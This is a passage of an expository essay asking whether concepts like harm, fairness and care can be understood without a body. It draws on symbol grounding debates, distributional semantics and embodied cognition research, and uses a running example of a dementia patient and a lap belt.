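# Embodiment and human value concepts: can pain, harm, fairness and care be understood without a body?

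## What it means for a value concept to need a body

Embodiment means having a body and perceiving and acting through it. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have long argued over how much of human thought depends on it. The question is especially hard to settle for value concepts, such as harm, fairness and care, which people use to judge what is good, bad, right or owed. Some think these concepts get their content from living in a body that can feel pain, be injured and die, so anything without such a body will sooner or later misapply them. Others think language conveys enough of what people learn through their bodies to make a body unnecessary.

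Language models have made this a practical question because they can write competently about the pain of a burn, though they have no body. A language model is a neural network trained to predict text. It represents each word or piece of a word as a long list of numbers and estimates which piece comes next. Training adjusts the network to make the correct piece more probable. Many models are then trained further to produce the kinds of answers that people rank highly.

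### Harnad's dictionary

The underlying puzzle, known as the symbol grounding problem, is how symbols can mean anything to a system if only other symbols define them. The psychologist Stevan Harnad gave the classic statement of it in *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990). He asked readers to imagine learning Chinese as a second language from only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary, which explains unknown strings of characters with other unknown strings. Harnad thought this hard but not hopeless, because people who decipher dead languages manage something like it by drawing on a language they already speak and their knowledge of the world. In the harsher version, Chinese is the learner's first language. The learner then has no other language to translate into and can look up definitions endlessly without reaching a meaning.

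Harnad's own solution to this circularity was to ground some words in the senses. A learner who can recognize horses and stripes by sight can attach the words "horse" and "stripes" to those abilities. Once the learner hears that a zebra is a horse with stripes, they can identify the first zebra they see. "Zebra" inherits its grounding from the other two words, so people don't need direct experience of everything they can name. In *Language Writ Large*, a dialogue with GPT-4, Harnad (2024) reports that about 1,000 words are enough to define all the rest of a dictionary, and that many different sets of words would work.

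A definition can surely teach someone a value concept like "embezzlement", but it may not be enough for "hurt". If words like "hurt" belong to the base, a learner who has only read about hurting lacks something needed to understand "harm", "cruelty" and "comfort". The dictionary result cannot settle this, because it leaves open which words the base contains.

Harm is also harder to ground than "zebra" because it has no particular look. A broken wrist, a slander and a stolen pension are all harms, but they share no visible feature. *Ultimate Grounding of Abstract Concepts* counts moral concepts as abstract and lists inner experience, language and social experience as further ways of grounding abstract concepts. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) also includes social grounding, which comes from taking part in a community's practice of giving reasons.

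Here, "grounding" means whatever connects a word or internal symbol to the thing it is about. Harnad (2003), in the encyclopedia entry *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, defines it more narrowly as the capacity to pick out what a word refers to, and says only a system with sensorimotor abilities (perception and movement) can have it. If that requirement is part of the definition, a system without a body fails before anyone has examined it. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, find five different uses of the word and object that tying a word to a sensory image only connects one representation to another, without explaining how either connects to the world. Ma and Narayanan (2026), in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, argue that a software agent that acts in a digital environment and gets consistent feedback from it can have grounding without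 any presence in physical space.

### What a body might supply

"Having a body" covers at least three things, and evidence about one of them is not evidence about the others.

The most obvious part of having a body is being able to perceive and move, such as seeing a face crumple, feeling the edge of a strap or pushing against a weight. Harnad's horse-spotter has this ability, and engineers add some of it when they give a model a camera or an arm.

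Inner feeling, or interoception, is the sensing of one's own bodily state, such as heartbeat, hunger or nausea. The hurting part of pain belongs with it. *Interoceptive grounding of conceptual knowledge* notes that research on concepts has traditionally concentrated on the five senses, and considers what signals from the internal organs contribute separately. Ratings reviewed in *Development of Abstract Word Knowledge* give some reason to expect a contribution, because people connected abstract words with sensations inside the body more strongly than they did concrete words, although emotion words accounted for part of the difference.

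A system has lived stakes if it can suffer damage or die and organizes its behaviour around preventing that. Organisms do this through homeostasis, which keeps internal variables such as energy and temperature within the range needed for survival. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, traces the difference between good and bad to the fact that some things help a fragile living system keep going and others threaten it. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025), in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, define the idea more exactly. An agent is vulnerable to the extent that its surroundings can damage the sensors, limbs or decision-making it relies on to stay alive. It is mortal if it can enter a state from which it will never act again. A character in an ordinary training simulation is not mortal in this sense, because when it "dies"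 the program resets the world and it starts over.

A system can have a body without having anything at stake. A warehouse robot sees and grasps, but it has no hunger and no life to lose. *Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes embodied AI as acting "without genuine concern", and treats what kind of body would bring concern as an open question. A simulated creature that dies permanently if it fails to find food does have something at stake, in a sense, even though it has no flesh.

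Some researchers doubt that stakes add anything special. Ma and Narayanan argue that survival is just a difficult, long-running goal in a demanding environment, and that a complex enough goal in software could serve the same purpose. But their argument is about intelligence, and whether a well-chosen goal could also replace mortality in an understanding of harm is a separate question. The two camps probably disagree most about this.

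### Three claims and one patient

An eighty-year-old man with dementia is on a hospital ward. He gets up at night, does not know where he is, and fell last week. A carer is thinking of fastening a belt across his lap to keep him in his chair. When the carer tried it yesterday, the man sat and looked at the window, and did not struggle or complain. Does the belt harm him?

The usual signs of harm are missing, since the man has no wound and has not cried out. But he cannot shift his weight off a sore hip or walk to the toilet, he may not remember that he could object, and his stillness could mean that he is content or that he has given up. The belt might also prevent another fall. If the carer asks an AI system that has no body, the claim that it needs a body to answer could mean any of three things.

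The boldest claim is that without a body the words mean nothing. The system prints "yes, this harms him", and the carer learns something true by reading it, but the words have meaning only for the carer. Harnad compares a chatbot to a dictionary, with words "parasitic" on the grounding of the people who wrote its text. A run of good answers does not refute this claim, because a system could always be right about belts and still mean nothing by what it prints. It would count against the claim if someone gave a convincing general account of how words come to refer and showed that a system trained on text meets its conditions, as Coelho Mollo and Millière attempt to do. By Harnad's own criterion, a bodiless system that picked out for itself which patients on the ward were coming to harm could refute the claim more tangibly. But it is hard to see how a system could do that without some feed from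 the ward, and such a feed begins to look like a sense. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still deeply divided on whether models understand what they write.

A more moderate claim is that a bodiless learner may use the words meaningfully but can never acquire the concepts themselves, only a borrowed version of them. Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, illustrates this with Mary, the scientist in a well-known thought experiment who has spent her life in a black-and-white room. She can use the word "red" correctly by deferring to people who see it, but her grasp of it is incomplete. Chalmers thinks "painful" would be like that for a thinker without senses. On this view, the system on the ward could report that nurses and relatives speak of restraint as harm, but it could not work out for itself why six hours on a sore hip is bad.

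A learner who has a concept but lacks the ingredient it supposedly requires would refute the claim that the ingredient is necessary. For example, if a person who has never felt pain could distinguish the painful from the merely unpleasant, say why the difference matters and recognize exceptions as other people do, then the concept of pain would not require having felt it. The concept might still require perception or lived stakes, since such a person has both. The answer may also differ between concepts. Chalmers allows that a thinker without senses could fully possess structural concepts such as cause, part and number. Fairness seems closer to these than harm does, because it concerns shares and turns.

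The third claim, that a learner without a body acquires a usable concept but misapplies it in unfamiliar cases, is the easiest to test. It is about generalization, the application of a concept to cases unlike those it was learned from. The learner succeeds if it applies the concept as people would. A system that has mostly read about harm alongside screams, blood and complaints might approve the belt because none of these is present. A system that has read the standard advice on restraints might object to the belt but not to the carer replacing it with an armchair so deep that the man cannot climb out, because armchairs aren't usually called restraints. Those who hold this claim expect that someone who has struggled out of a deep chair would immediately see the likeness to the belt.

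If judges with and without bodies agreed as closely on strange cases as on ordinary ones, that would count against the claim. The claim would be supported if their disagreement grew as the cases became stranger and shrank once the learner gained the missing ingredient. Either result could mislead, because an "unfamiliar" case may have appeared in a model's training text, or the model may fail for reasons unrelated to bodies. People also disagree about cases like the belt, so judgments should be compared with the range of human answers rather than a single right one.

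These are different theses, not progressively weaker versions of one. Anyone who says that bodiless systems fail only in odd cases grants that they can acquire the concept. Someone who thinks these systems' words are meaningless can still accept that the systems never fail.

Evidence that the body takes part in a concept also doesn't show that the concept needs the body. Trott makes this point about language in *Humans, LLMs, and the symbol grounding problem (pt. 1)*. Reading the word "kick" activates brain areas similar to those that people use in kicking, so some bodily simulation happens during reading, but it could be a by-product. To show that understanding needs the bodily process, researchers have to disturb that process and see whether understanding suffers.

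### Past bodies, present bodies and consciousness

The question matters for AI because people already ask AI systems how to treat one another and, as Christov-Moore and colleagues note, artificial agents are entering work such as eldercare. A model trained on text has only people's reports of pain. Heylighen denies that language models have the vulnerability that feeling requires, but he thinks they absorb human values from what people write, and that the real difficulty is getting them to apply those values intelligently. If applying them well takes a body, more text of the same kind will not fix the problem, and the systems will be least reliable in cases where a carer has the least information.

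An emulated human brain is a hypothetical computer copy of a particular person's brain, detailed enough to think as that person did. It might run on a server without limbs or a stomach, but it would still have concepts the person learned in a body, such as toothache. So "needs a body" may mean needing to have had one or needing to have one now. Chalmers makes the same distinction about the senses, separating the thesis that thinking requires having been able to sense at some time from the thesis that it requires being able to sense while thinking.

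Having had a body in the past seems to be enough for knowing what pain is, since someone whose hand has gone numb still knows what a burn is. It is less clear whether having faced damage and death in the past is enough for care. If care depends on continuing to face them, a brain emulation with several backup copies would no longer meet that condition, even though it would remember being mortal. Its understanding of harm might drift, or it might understand harm as well as before but mind it less. Neither possibility can be tested, because no such emulation exists.

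Needing a body is also a different claim from needing consciousness, or subjective experience. Harnad grants that a robot might live among people for a lifetime, picking out everything its words refer to, and feel nothing. Chalmers argues that, conversely, a thinker could be conscious without ever having sensed anything. The two claims are easy to confuse because "inner feeling" can mean either a signal about the body's condition, which a machine could have much as a car has a fuel gauge, or a felt experience such as an ache. People usually have both at once, so the two are hard to separate in experiments on people.

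A thought experiment by the physiologist Thiago França, in *I, Large Language Model* on the American Philosophical Association's blog, shows why it is important to keep the claims separate. A woman born without taste or smell studies gastronomy until her descriptions match what other people perceive. She can even describe dishes that nobody has cooked. França concludes that she experiences little or nothing of the flavours she describes, and that any experience a language model had would be just as empty. That may be true. But describing a new dish correctly requires generalization, and the example assumes that she can do it. Only evidence can settle whether anyone could do this from descriptions alone.

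## Can words learned only from text have meaning?

Some philosophers and linguists think that skill with descriptions can never amount to meaning, because text contains only the outward form of language and meaning lies outside it. Their opponents reply that form carries more than this view allows, or that much of meaning was always inside language. Both sides have mostly argued about words like "coconut" and "Paris", but harm and fairness are harder cases for almost everyone.

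### A room and an octopus

The philosopher John Searle gave the argument its most famous form in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese sitting in a room with a rulebook in his own language. People outside pass in questions written in Chinese. The man looks up the characters by their shape, copies out the ones the rulebook prescribes and passes them back. The people outside take him for a fluent speaker, but he understands neither the questions nor his answers. A computer running a program also works on symbols purely by their shape, so Searle concluded that running a program cannot be enough for understanding.

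Some critics replied that the man is only one part of a system, and that the whole system of man, rulebook and paper might understand Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorize the rulebook and still not know what any character meant. Others proposed putting the room inside a robot and feeding it signals from a camera. Searle thought this would only give the man more symbols to shuffle. Anyone who accepts that answer can't use the Chinese room to argue that robots could understand language but chatbots couldn't, because the argument rules out understanding in both.

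The man also has everything a body might supply. He can see and move, he knows what toothache feels like, and he can die. But the character for "pain" means nothing to him, because nothing connects it with that feeling.

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller aimed a similar argument at language models. By "form", as Rhee explains in *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), they meant any observable realization of language, such as marks, pixels or bytes. By "meaning" they meant a relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. Their argument then runs roughly like this:

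1. Meaning is a relation between form and something outside language.
2. A system trained only on text receives form and nothing else.
3. Nobody can work out what form is related to by studying form alone.
4. So a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning.

Bender and Koller use a thought experiment to argue that meaning cannot be learned from the form of language alone. Two English speakers stranded on separate islands exchange telegraph messages through an undersea cable. A superintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it learns the statistical patterns in the signals so well that it can cut the cable and answer both castaways itself. Bender and Koller expected the octopus to fail when a castaway asked a question about objects it had never perceived, such as how to build a coconut catapult.

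Language models now answer such questions well, so Coelho Mollo and Millière retell the story with an octopus that the castaways might never detect. In this version, the octopus makes no revealing mistake, and only intuition supports the claim that its messages are meaningless. They also doubt that form and meaning can be separated so cleanly. The verbs in "veni, vidi, vici" follow the order of the events, and more generally, patterns in how words occur together reflect the world that people were describing. If so, the octopus has some evidence about the world beyond the cable.

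The octopus is an odd stand-in for a chatbot because it is a living animal that can presumably be hurt. If a castaway cabled that her ankle hurts, the octopus might know what pain feels like, but it would have no direct evidence that the signal refers to pain. So neither feelings nor having something at stake can give a word its meaning without some link to the word. They might still help a clever octopus find that link if it noticed that certain signals come and go in the same pattern as its own injuries, whereas a chatbot has no injuries to compare with the signals.

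### Counting a word's neighbours

How much a system can learn about the world from text depends partly on how it extracts the information. Distributional semantics, which represents a word's meaning by the contexts in which it occurs, goes back to the structural linguistics of the 1950s. Its simplest form only requires choosing some context words and counting how often each word of interest occurs near them in a collection of text. The counts below are invented.

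| Word | Near "wound" | Near "doctor" | Near "gift" |
|---|---|---|---|
| pain | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| harm | 7 | 2 | 0 |
| relief | 4 | 7 | 0 |

Each row is a vector, a list of numbers that can be pictured as an arrow. Words that occur in similar contexts have arrows pointing in similar directions, and the usual measure of their similarity is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. The cosine is the sum of the products of the two rows' matching entries, divided by the product of the arrows' lengths. An arrow's length is the square root of the sum of its squared entries. Since counts are never negative, the cosine ranges from 0, for words that share no contexts, to 1, for words that occur in the same contexts in the same proportions.

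For "pain" and "harm", the products add up to 56 + 12 + 0 = 68. The arrow for "pain" has length √(64 + 36) = 10 and the arrow for "harm" has length √(49 + 4) ≈ 7.28, so the cosine is 68 / 72.8 ≈ 0.93. For "pain" and "relief", the products add up to 32 + 42 + 0 = 74. The arrow for "relief" has length √(16 + 49) ≈ 8.06, so the cosine is 74 / 80.6 ≈ 0.92. A word that occurred only near "gift", such as "ribbon", would have a cosine of 0 with all three.

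These counts separate words for injuries from words for presents, but they barely separate "pain" from "relief", because people talk about both in the same contexts. The problem is more the choice of contexts than text itself. Suppose we add a fourth column for "welcome", and "relief" occurs near it nine times while "pain" and "harm" never do. The similarity between "pain" and "harm" stays at 0.93, but the similarity between "pain" and "relief" drops to 0.61.

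More columns would not fix two problems with counting. Each word gets one row for all its uses, so "harm" in "no harm done" and "grievous bodily harm" adds to the same totals. Counting also ignores word order, so "the drug eased the pain" and "the pain eased the drug" yield identical counts.

Language models also use vectors, but they compute a new one for each occurrence of a word. A token, meaning a word or piece of a word, starts with the same vector wherever it appears. Over many layers, a mechanism called attention adds information from the surrounding tokens, weighted by learned relevance, so the final vector for "harm" in "no harm done" reflects the "no". Training a model to predict the next word also teaches it to distinguish words that appear in similar contexts. After "the morphine brought him some", the next word is much more likely to be "relief" than "pain", and a model that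 treated the two as near-synonyms would keep getting such sentences wrong. A system can therefore learn from text alone that pain and relief are different, though this doesn't show that it has learned which one is bad. How close its concepts come to human ones has to be measured.

### Meaning from a word's role

Perhaps there is nothing to know about a word's meaning beyond what text can teach. Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill argued in 2022 that language models capture important aspects of meaning. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* reports their reason, which is that meaning comes from how internal states relate to one another and not from direct reference to the world. This is easiest to accept for a word like "and", which nobody can point at. Knowing the word means knowing how the truth of "it is cold and wet" depends on the truth of "it is cold" and "it is wet".

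"Unfair" is like "and" in that much of its meaning seems to lie in the inferences it supports. Someone who calls the division of a cake unfair implies that somebody got less than they were due, and that whoever cut it should explain the division or redo it. The complaint no longer holds if the person with the small slice asked for a small one. Written arguments are full of such inferences, and a learner who could follow all of them, including the unusual ones, would seem to know what "unfair" means.

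Harm has a role too, since it gives grounds for blame, compensation and prevention. But much of that role is the opposite of benefit's role. People avoid harm and resent it, while they seek benefit and give thanks for it. If words had only their relations to other words, we could swap the good and bad words throughout the language and keep much of the pattern. The two roles aren't exact opposites, because consent can excuse a harm, whereas a benefit needs no excuse. A learner with enough text could probably use such differences to tell the two sides apart. A critic will say that this learner knows harm only as the thing people avoid, and has no idea why they avoid it.

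*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* puts the objection more generally. It argues that models clearly contain systematic relations between representations, but that whether those relations amount to human meaning is a separate question. In people, the roles words play depend on perception, action and shared norms, and the model has copied the structure without these. Defenders of role-based meaning can answer that this assumes perception, action and shared norms are necessary for meaning, which is the point in dispute. It is hard to say what bodily experience the meaning of "and" depends on, but much easier for "hurt", so the objection is stronger for harm than for fairness.

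### Five kinds of grounding

Most participants in the debate think that relations between words need some link to the world to give the words meaning, but they disagree about what counts as a link. Coelho Mollo and Millière sort the possible links into five kinds, shown here with "harm" as used on the ward where a carer is considering a lap belt.

| Kind of grounding | What it links | "Harm" on the ward |
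|---|---|---|
| Referential | a representation and the thing it is about | the word and what is happening to the man |
| Sensorimotor | a representation and stored perceptions or movements | the word and the remembered sight of a wince |
| Relational | a representation and other representations | "harm", "injury" and "blame" |
| Communicative | the understanding of two people in conversation | carer and daughter agree that distress counts |
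| Epistemic | a representation and a store of knowledge | the word and the hospital's guidance on restraints |

They hold that only referential grounding answers Harnad's question. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, agrees but thinks their problem remains unsolved. In Cojocariu's summary, they set aside the other kinds of grounding because some only connect representations with one another, and the rest either presuppose the meaning they should explain or defer the question.

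On Coelho Mollo and Millière's account, a state inside a system refers to something only if it carries information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and has the function of carrying that information. It has this function if evolution or learning kept it because it carried the information, just as hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping explains why there are still hearts. A state can misrepresent something only if it has such a function, so smoke can't. Cells in the visual cortex can, because they have the function of detecting edges. When an optical illusion makes them fire where there is no edge, they misrepresent the scene.

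Text gives a model information about the world at second hand, which is also how most people learn about enriched uranium or democracy. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat the model as another link in that chain of testimony. It is harder to establish that the model's internal states have the function of carrying this information, because training on text directly rewards only the prediction of the next token. Their main argument concerns the later stage in which developers adjust a model to match people's preferences between pairs of answers. If the judges always prefer the more truthful answer, the adjustment strengthens internal states that help the model produce true answers. Those states help because they carry information about the facts, so they acquire the function of tracking the facts, even if the model still makes mistakes.

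More tentatively, they argue that prediction alone is sometimes enough. Researchers trained a network called Othello-GPT to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello, without giving it the rules or a board. It still developed internal patterns that recorded whether each square was "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they flipped a square in this internal record, the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Keeping track of the board is an efficient way to predict moves, so training favoured it. However, games have fixed pieces and strict rules, and Coelho Mollo and Millière expect prediction alone to work only in limited domains.

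For value words, the argument depends mainly on preference training, because harm is nothing like an Othello board. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that harmlessness, as a standard, concerns the world as much as truth does, since avoiding harm takes sensitivity to what an answer might lead to. But while a judge comparing two answers about the year of a battle can look it up, a judge comparing two answers about the lap belt can't see the ward and never learns what happened to the man's hip. Preference training strengthens whatever states predict the judge's verdict. If judges overlook the harm in a chair too deep to climb out of, a state that doesn't track that harm still fully serves its function. By the theory's own standard, the state may therefore represent what judges disapprove of rather than harm. One could reply that verdicts are evidence of harm just as they are evidence of truth,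 and that judges get facts wrong too. How much this reply helps depends on how well people can recognize harm from a written description.

This is less of a problem for fairness, because whether people would accept an arrangement on reflection is part of what makes it fair. A state that tracks people's verdicts is therefore closer to tracking fairness itself, although a few hired judges may not represent a whole community.

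Even if a model's words refer to things in the world, the model may not apply them as people do. In a summary written after the paper appeared, Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that models' contents may be partly or wholly "alien", tracking features that matter for prediction or reward but don't match human concepts. A state like that could be about something real and still lead the model to misapply "harm". They also don't claim that models understand anything. Wojciech Kryszak, a reader, objected in a comment on the summary that people also tune the internal states of a simple industrial controller to guide successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière might accept the comparison, since on their account cells can represent edges without knowing anything about edges.

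Another defence of reference in language models relies on the histories of use behind the words in training text, rather than on functions. Mandelkern and Linzen made this argument in 2024, and Rhee describes it. A person who has only heard the name "Peano" can refer to the mathematician because the name has come down through a chain of speakers from people who knew him. A model's use of the name is also at the end of such a chain. Koch made the case in 2025 for proper names and certain basic terms, but it transfers poorly to value words. Nobody fixed what "fair" applies to by an act of naming, as somebody did with "Peano", and communities are still revising what it applies to.

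### Borrowed grounding

*A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* accepts that models inherit a great deal from human text and denies that this solves the problem. People did the work of connecting words to the world, it argues, and a model circumvents that work by recombining the results. The paper compares two routes from a question to an answer. For a person's situation *h*, let *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*) be the set of propositions that a well-informed person could draw from reliable sources, and *P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) the set that a reader would take from the model's output. The model's answer is sound if the second set lies inside the first:

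*P*<sub>AI</sub>(*h*) ⊆ *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*)

People also have a direct connection to the world through experience, which the model lacks. Someone who reads that snow is white can go and look at snow, while the model only gets more sentences about it. Even the model's output expresses a proposition only when a reader interprets it.

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that the connection runs through people, so the two sides largely agree on the facts. They stress that people rely on testimony too. The obvious reply is that someone who learns about uranium from a book has handled other metals, whereas a model has no first-hand experience to build on. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this complete dependence a substantial difference, but they don't think it prevents reference. The paper concludes that "inheritance is not possession", but the phrase is poorly chosen because heirs do own what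 they inherit. The two sides disagree about whether meaning can be inherited outright in the same way.

The borrowing argument is strongest for fairness because it adds a point about social practice. A carer who calls the belt fair to the other patients can expect to be asked why and may have to withdraw the claim, and people will hold her responsible if she was wrong. The paper argues that feedback training doesn't put a model in this position. Training changes the model's parameters, but the model does not weigh the reward as a reason, and responsibility stays with the people who build and use it. This requirement does not explicitly include a body, but it may implicitly include lived stakes, because it is hard to see what holding someone responsible would amount to if nothing could go well or badly for them.

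The paper's formal test handles value words less well than its philosophical argument does. The paper allows *P*<sub>human</sub>(*h*) to contain inconsistent readings. If reliable sources disagree about lap belts, the set contains both "this harms him" and "this does not harm him", and a model passes with either answer. The test can therefore catch an invented hospital policy but not a misjudgment about a contested harm. More usefully, the paper predicts that borrowing succeeds where the training text contains consistent, accurate and well-distributed examples and fails elsewhere. But a person who knew a subject only from books would fail in the same places, so such failures wouldn't by themselves show that lacking a body was the cause.

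Like Searle, the paper extends its argument to cameras and robots, arguing that they process digital representations and don't experience the world. But the human brain also has to interpret signals, such as those from the optic nerve. Unless human signals differ in some relevant way, the argument may imply that people lack grounding too. The paper says the difference is experience, which makes the question about grounding a question about consciousness. It concedes that philosophers still dispute whether a sufficiently rich coupling of sensing and acting could be enough.

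### Feedback without a body

Ma and Narayanan take no position on whether text alone can supply meaning. They define intelligence as motivation, prediction, an understanding of causes and learning from experience, and argue that all of these except prediction require grounding. On their account, a purely predictive model has correlations between symbols but no ranking of states from better to worse. It could distinguish "pain" from "relief" perfectly and still have no basis for ranking one above the other. The ranking has to come from outside the model, and they count people's preferences between answers as one source.

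They illustrate how an agent without a body could get such an ordering by imagining a language model that works on the internet, stores its memory in files and can write its own tools. A cooperative human asks it to make a certain amount of money by a deadline. It sells code fixes and small programs, compares what each method earns and shifts to the ones that pay best.

Money is a convenient example because it is already a number. If the agent sells a faulty repair, its income rises, but the customer's loss goes unrecorded unless the customer complains. An environment like this could probably teach something about fairness, since trading partners who feel cheated stop trading. Harm produces no such regular signal online. People get one from their own bodies, because a burn hurts at once, without anyone having to report it. But to detect harm to others, people too have to rely on indirect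 signs such as faces and complaints. Anyone who thinks bodies teach the general concept of harm therefore has to explain how feeling one's own harm teaches a person about harm to others. Ma and Narayanan don't address this, since they allow that an "uncaring" algorithm could be intelligent.

### Words without a single referent

The idea that a word refers by being attached to an object works for "coconut" but not for "harm" or "fairness". Rhee proposes that reference is instead a profile, a structured set of descriptions, memories, perceptions, inferences, feelings, social uses and habits of correction that together settle what people are talking about. People can't inspect each other's mental images, so they judge whether someone knows what "unfair" refers to by whether that person draws the right distinctions, explains them and accepts correction. A language model can do much of this in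 conversation, but it lacks the parts of the profile that come from perception, memory and feeling. Rhee concludes that any reference it has is derivative, acquired through language.

The missing parts may not matter much for fairness. Like democracy, fairness depends on practices that people pass on largely by talking. A learner mainly needs the inferences that involve the concept, a record of the practice and perhaps a role in it. Some harms also depend on social practices. Slander harms people because their reputation affects how others treat them, and stealing a pension harms people because a pension is their income in retirement.

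A sore hip is different, because it is bad regardless of any social practice. If everybody at the hospital considered lap belts harmless, the man's hip would hurt just as much, and they would all be wrong. The word "harm" therefore needs some connection to the actual condition of people's bodies, against which claims about harm can be corrected. Text can provide that connection indirectly when someone who has sat strapped in a chair for six hours describes it afterwards, but patients with advanced dementia rarely write such descriptions.

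## What the body is said to add to pain, harm, fairness and care

A carer who wonders what the lap belt does to her patient can strap herself into the chair for an hour. She would surely learn something, but it is hard to say what her own aching hip adds to her concept of harm, or whether she could have learned the same thing another way. Psychologists and philosophers have proposed several ways that the body contributes to a concept. Their theories start from different aspects of having a body, so they disagree about what someone who lacked one of those aspects would get wrong.

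### Re-enacting past experience

In *Perceptual symbol systems*, Barsalou (1999) proposed that people think with the same brain systems they perceive with. When someone looks at a cup, they attend to part of the experience, such as the shape, and memory stores a rough record of the brain activity behind it. Records of many cups combine into what he calls a simulator, which can partly re-create that activity when no cup is present. In his account, having the concept of a cup means being able to re-create the activity in this way, which need not involve conscious images.

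On the rival view, the brain translates perceptions into symbols that no longer resemble them, much as the word "cup" doesn't resemble a cup. If the word is printed at a tilt, it still refers to the same upright cup. But if a re-enacted perception of a cup is tilted, it stands for a cup that has tipped over. So for Barsalou, a symbol's make-up affects its meaning, and that make-up depends on the senses that produced it. Creatures with different senses may therefore have concepts that refer to different things.

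Barsalou grants that perceiving the outside world alone could never yield abstract concepts. The theory therefore also covers inner events, such as being hungry, being happy or comparing two things. An abstract concept picks out part of a sequence of outer and inner events. In the sequence for "true", someone imagines a balloon above a cloud, looks outside and finds that the scene matches. Anger involves a mismatch, because something the person wanted and expected has not happened, along with strong feeling and an urge to retaliate or remove the obstacle. A baby whose feed is late goes through such a sequence long before learning any of the words.

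Fairness could work in a similar way. A child expects a slice of cake like everyone else's, gets a smaller one and compares them. None of these steps has to involve pain. In the sequence for harm, somebody was all right, something happened and now they are worse off. When a pension is stolen, "worse off" can mean having less money, but in the belt example it has to include the ache. Barsalou acknowledges that his examples show only that such accounts are possible. In a pilot study with Karen Olseth Solomon, though, people mentioned event sequences and inner states more often when describing truth and magic than when describing cars and watermelons.

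People can picture the Cheshire Cat or Harnad's zebra from a description, but only by combining pieces they already have. Barsalou points out that it is easy to imagine a chair running but hard to imagine a watermelon running, because a watermelon has no legs. Someone who has never felt pain may have the same difficulty with "a stabbing pain in the hip", because they can imagine the hip and the knife but have no experience of pain to add.

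### Fairness as balance

The linguist George Lakoff and the philosopher Mark Johnson trace abstract concepts to perception and movement through metaphor. In *Mark Johnson on Meaning, Metaphor, and the Body*, Johnson includes justice, love and rights among the concepts that draw on sensorimotor experience. For example, people say they have "a long way to go" before finishing a theory because they think of a purposeful activity as a journey. Such metaphors are based on simple patterns that recur in bodily life. Open Road Media's summary of Johnson's book *The Body in Mind* lists balance, scale, force and cycles among these patterns.

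Lakoff counts roughly two dozen metaphors for morality. In one, well-being is wealth, so a favour creates a debt and revenge settles a score. Moral accounts, like financial ones, are supposed to balance, and toddlers learn what balance is through their bodies, by falling over. In another metaphor, fairness is the distribution of objects, whether in equal portions, by an impartial rule or according to people's rights.

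Barsalou thinks metaphor elaborates abstract concepts but cannot be the whole of them. Someone who knew only that anger is like hot liquid bursting out of a container would hardly know what anger is. They would also need some direct understanding of anger to determine which features of the liquid carry over. Similarly, someone who knew only that fairness is like a level pair of scales would not know whether to weigh hours worked, needs or the number of people.

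The metaphors are also a weak reason to think that fairness needs a body, because they are common in written language. A learner with enough text will encounter debts of gratitude, settled scores and balanced judgments, and can learn which inferences go with them. Lakoff and Johnson could answer that such a learner lacks the experience that makes sense of these phrases. But then their theory should predict some particular mistake about fairness in a person who has never stood upright, and it isn't obvious what that mistake would be.

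### Feelings as a way into abstract words

Kousta, Vigliocco and colleagues (2011), in *The representation of abstract words*, give emotion the role in abstract thought that Lakoff and Johnson give to movement. A small child can learn "cup" by noticing what is around when people say it, but can't learn "courage" this way because there is nothing to look at. Words for feelings fall in between, because the child can't see happiness but can feel it when somebody names it. Kousta and colleagues suggest that children learn from such words that a word can refer to something inside a person, which helps them learn other abstract words. *Development of Abstract Word Knowledge* gives the example of a child who links "love" with the feeling of being cuddled.

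The idea grew out of an experiment in which people recognized abstract words faster than concrete ones, the reverse of the usual result. Kousta and colleagues matched 40 abstract and 40 concrete words for length, frequency, how easily they call up an image or a context, and other properties. They then asked 58 people to decide whether strings of letters were real words. On average, people recognized the abstract words in 568 milliseconds and the concrete words in 590. In further analyses, the researchers traced the advantage to emotion, since abstract words tend to be more strongly positive or negative. People also learn emotional abstract words earlier than neutral ones, but emotion accounts for just under 8% of the variation in the age at which adults say they learned abstract words.

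Winter (2023), in *Abstract concepts and emotion*, tested how widely abstract words tend to be more emotional than concrete ones. The pattern appeared in eight of ten languages besides English, but not in Mandarin or Cantonese. It was weak, and in the largest English data set emotion accounted for only 2.8% of the variation in how concrete people rated words. When Winter instead used ratings of how strongly people experience a word's meaning through the senses, the pattern reversed, and words closer to the senses were more emotional. Winter also cites an experiment in which people's difficulty in identifying their own emotions made no difference to how emotion affected their processing of abstract and concrete words. This difficulty should have made a difference if understanding one's feelings were necessary for abstract words.

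Winter's criticism is mainly about abstract words in general, most of which are not very emotional. "Harm" and "care" may well belong to the emotional minority that the theory does describe. Winter also suggests that abstract words get their emotional tone through language, which is a more serious problem for anyone who thinks these words require feelings. Other researchers have estimated the emotional tone of Italian words only from the contexts in which they occur, and found that it strongly predicts how concrete people rate them. If tone is that easy to recover from text, a learner without a body can find out which words people feel strongly about. This poses little problem for Kousta and colleagues, who always gave language a large part in abstract meaning.

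### Bodily signals that guide choice

In the 1990s, the neurologist Antonio Damasio proposed a theory of how people choose, rather than of what words mean. In this theory, a bad outcome changes the state of the body, for instance by tightening the stomach or speeding up the heart, and the brain links that state to the situation that led to it. When a similar option comes up later, the brain brings the state back, and the person feels some of the old unease before they finish thinking the option through. Damasio called these signals somatic markers. They steer people away from some options and towards others, which leaves fewer to reason about.

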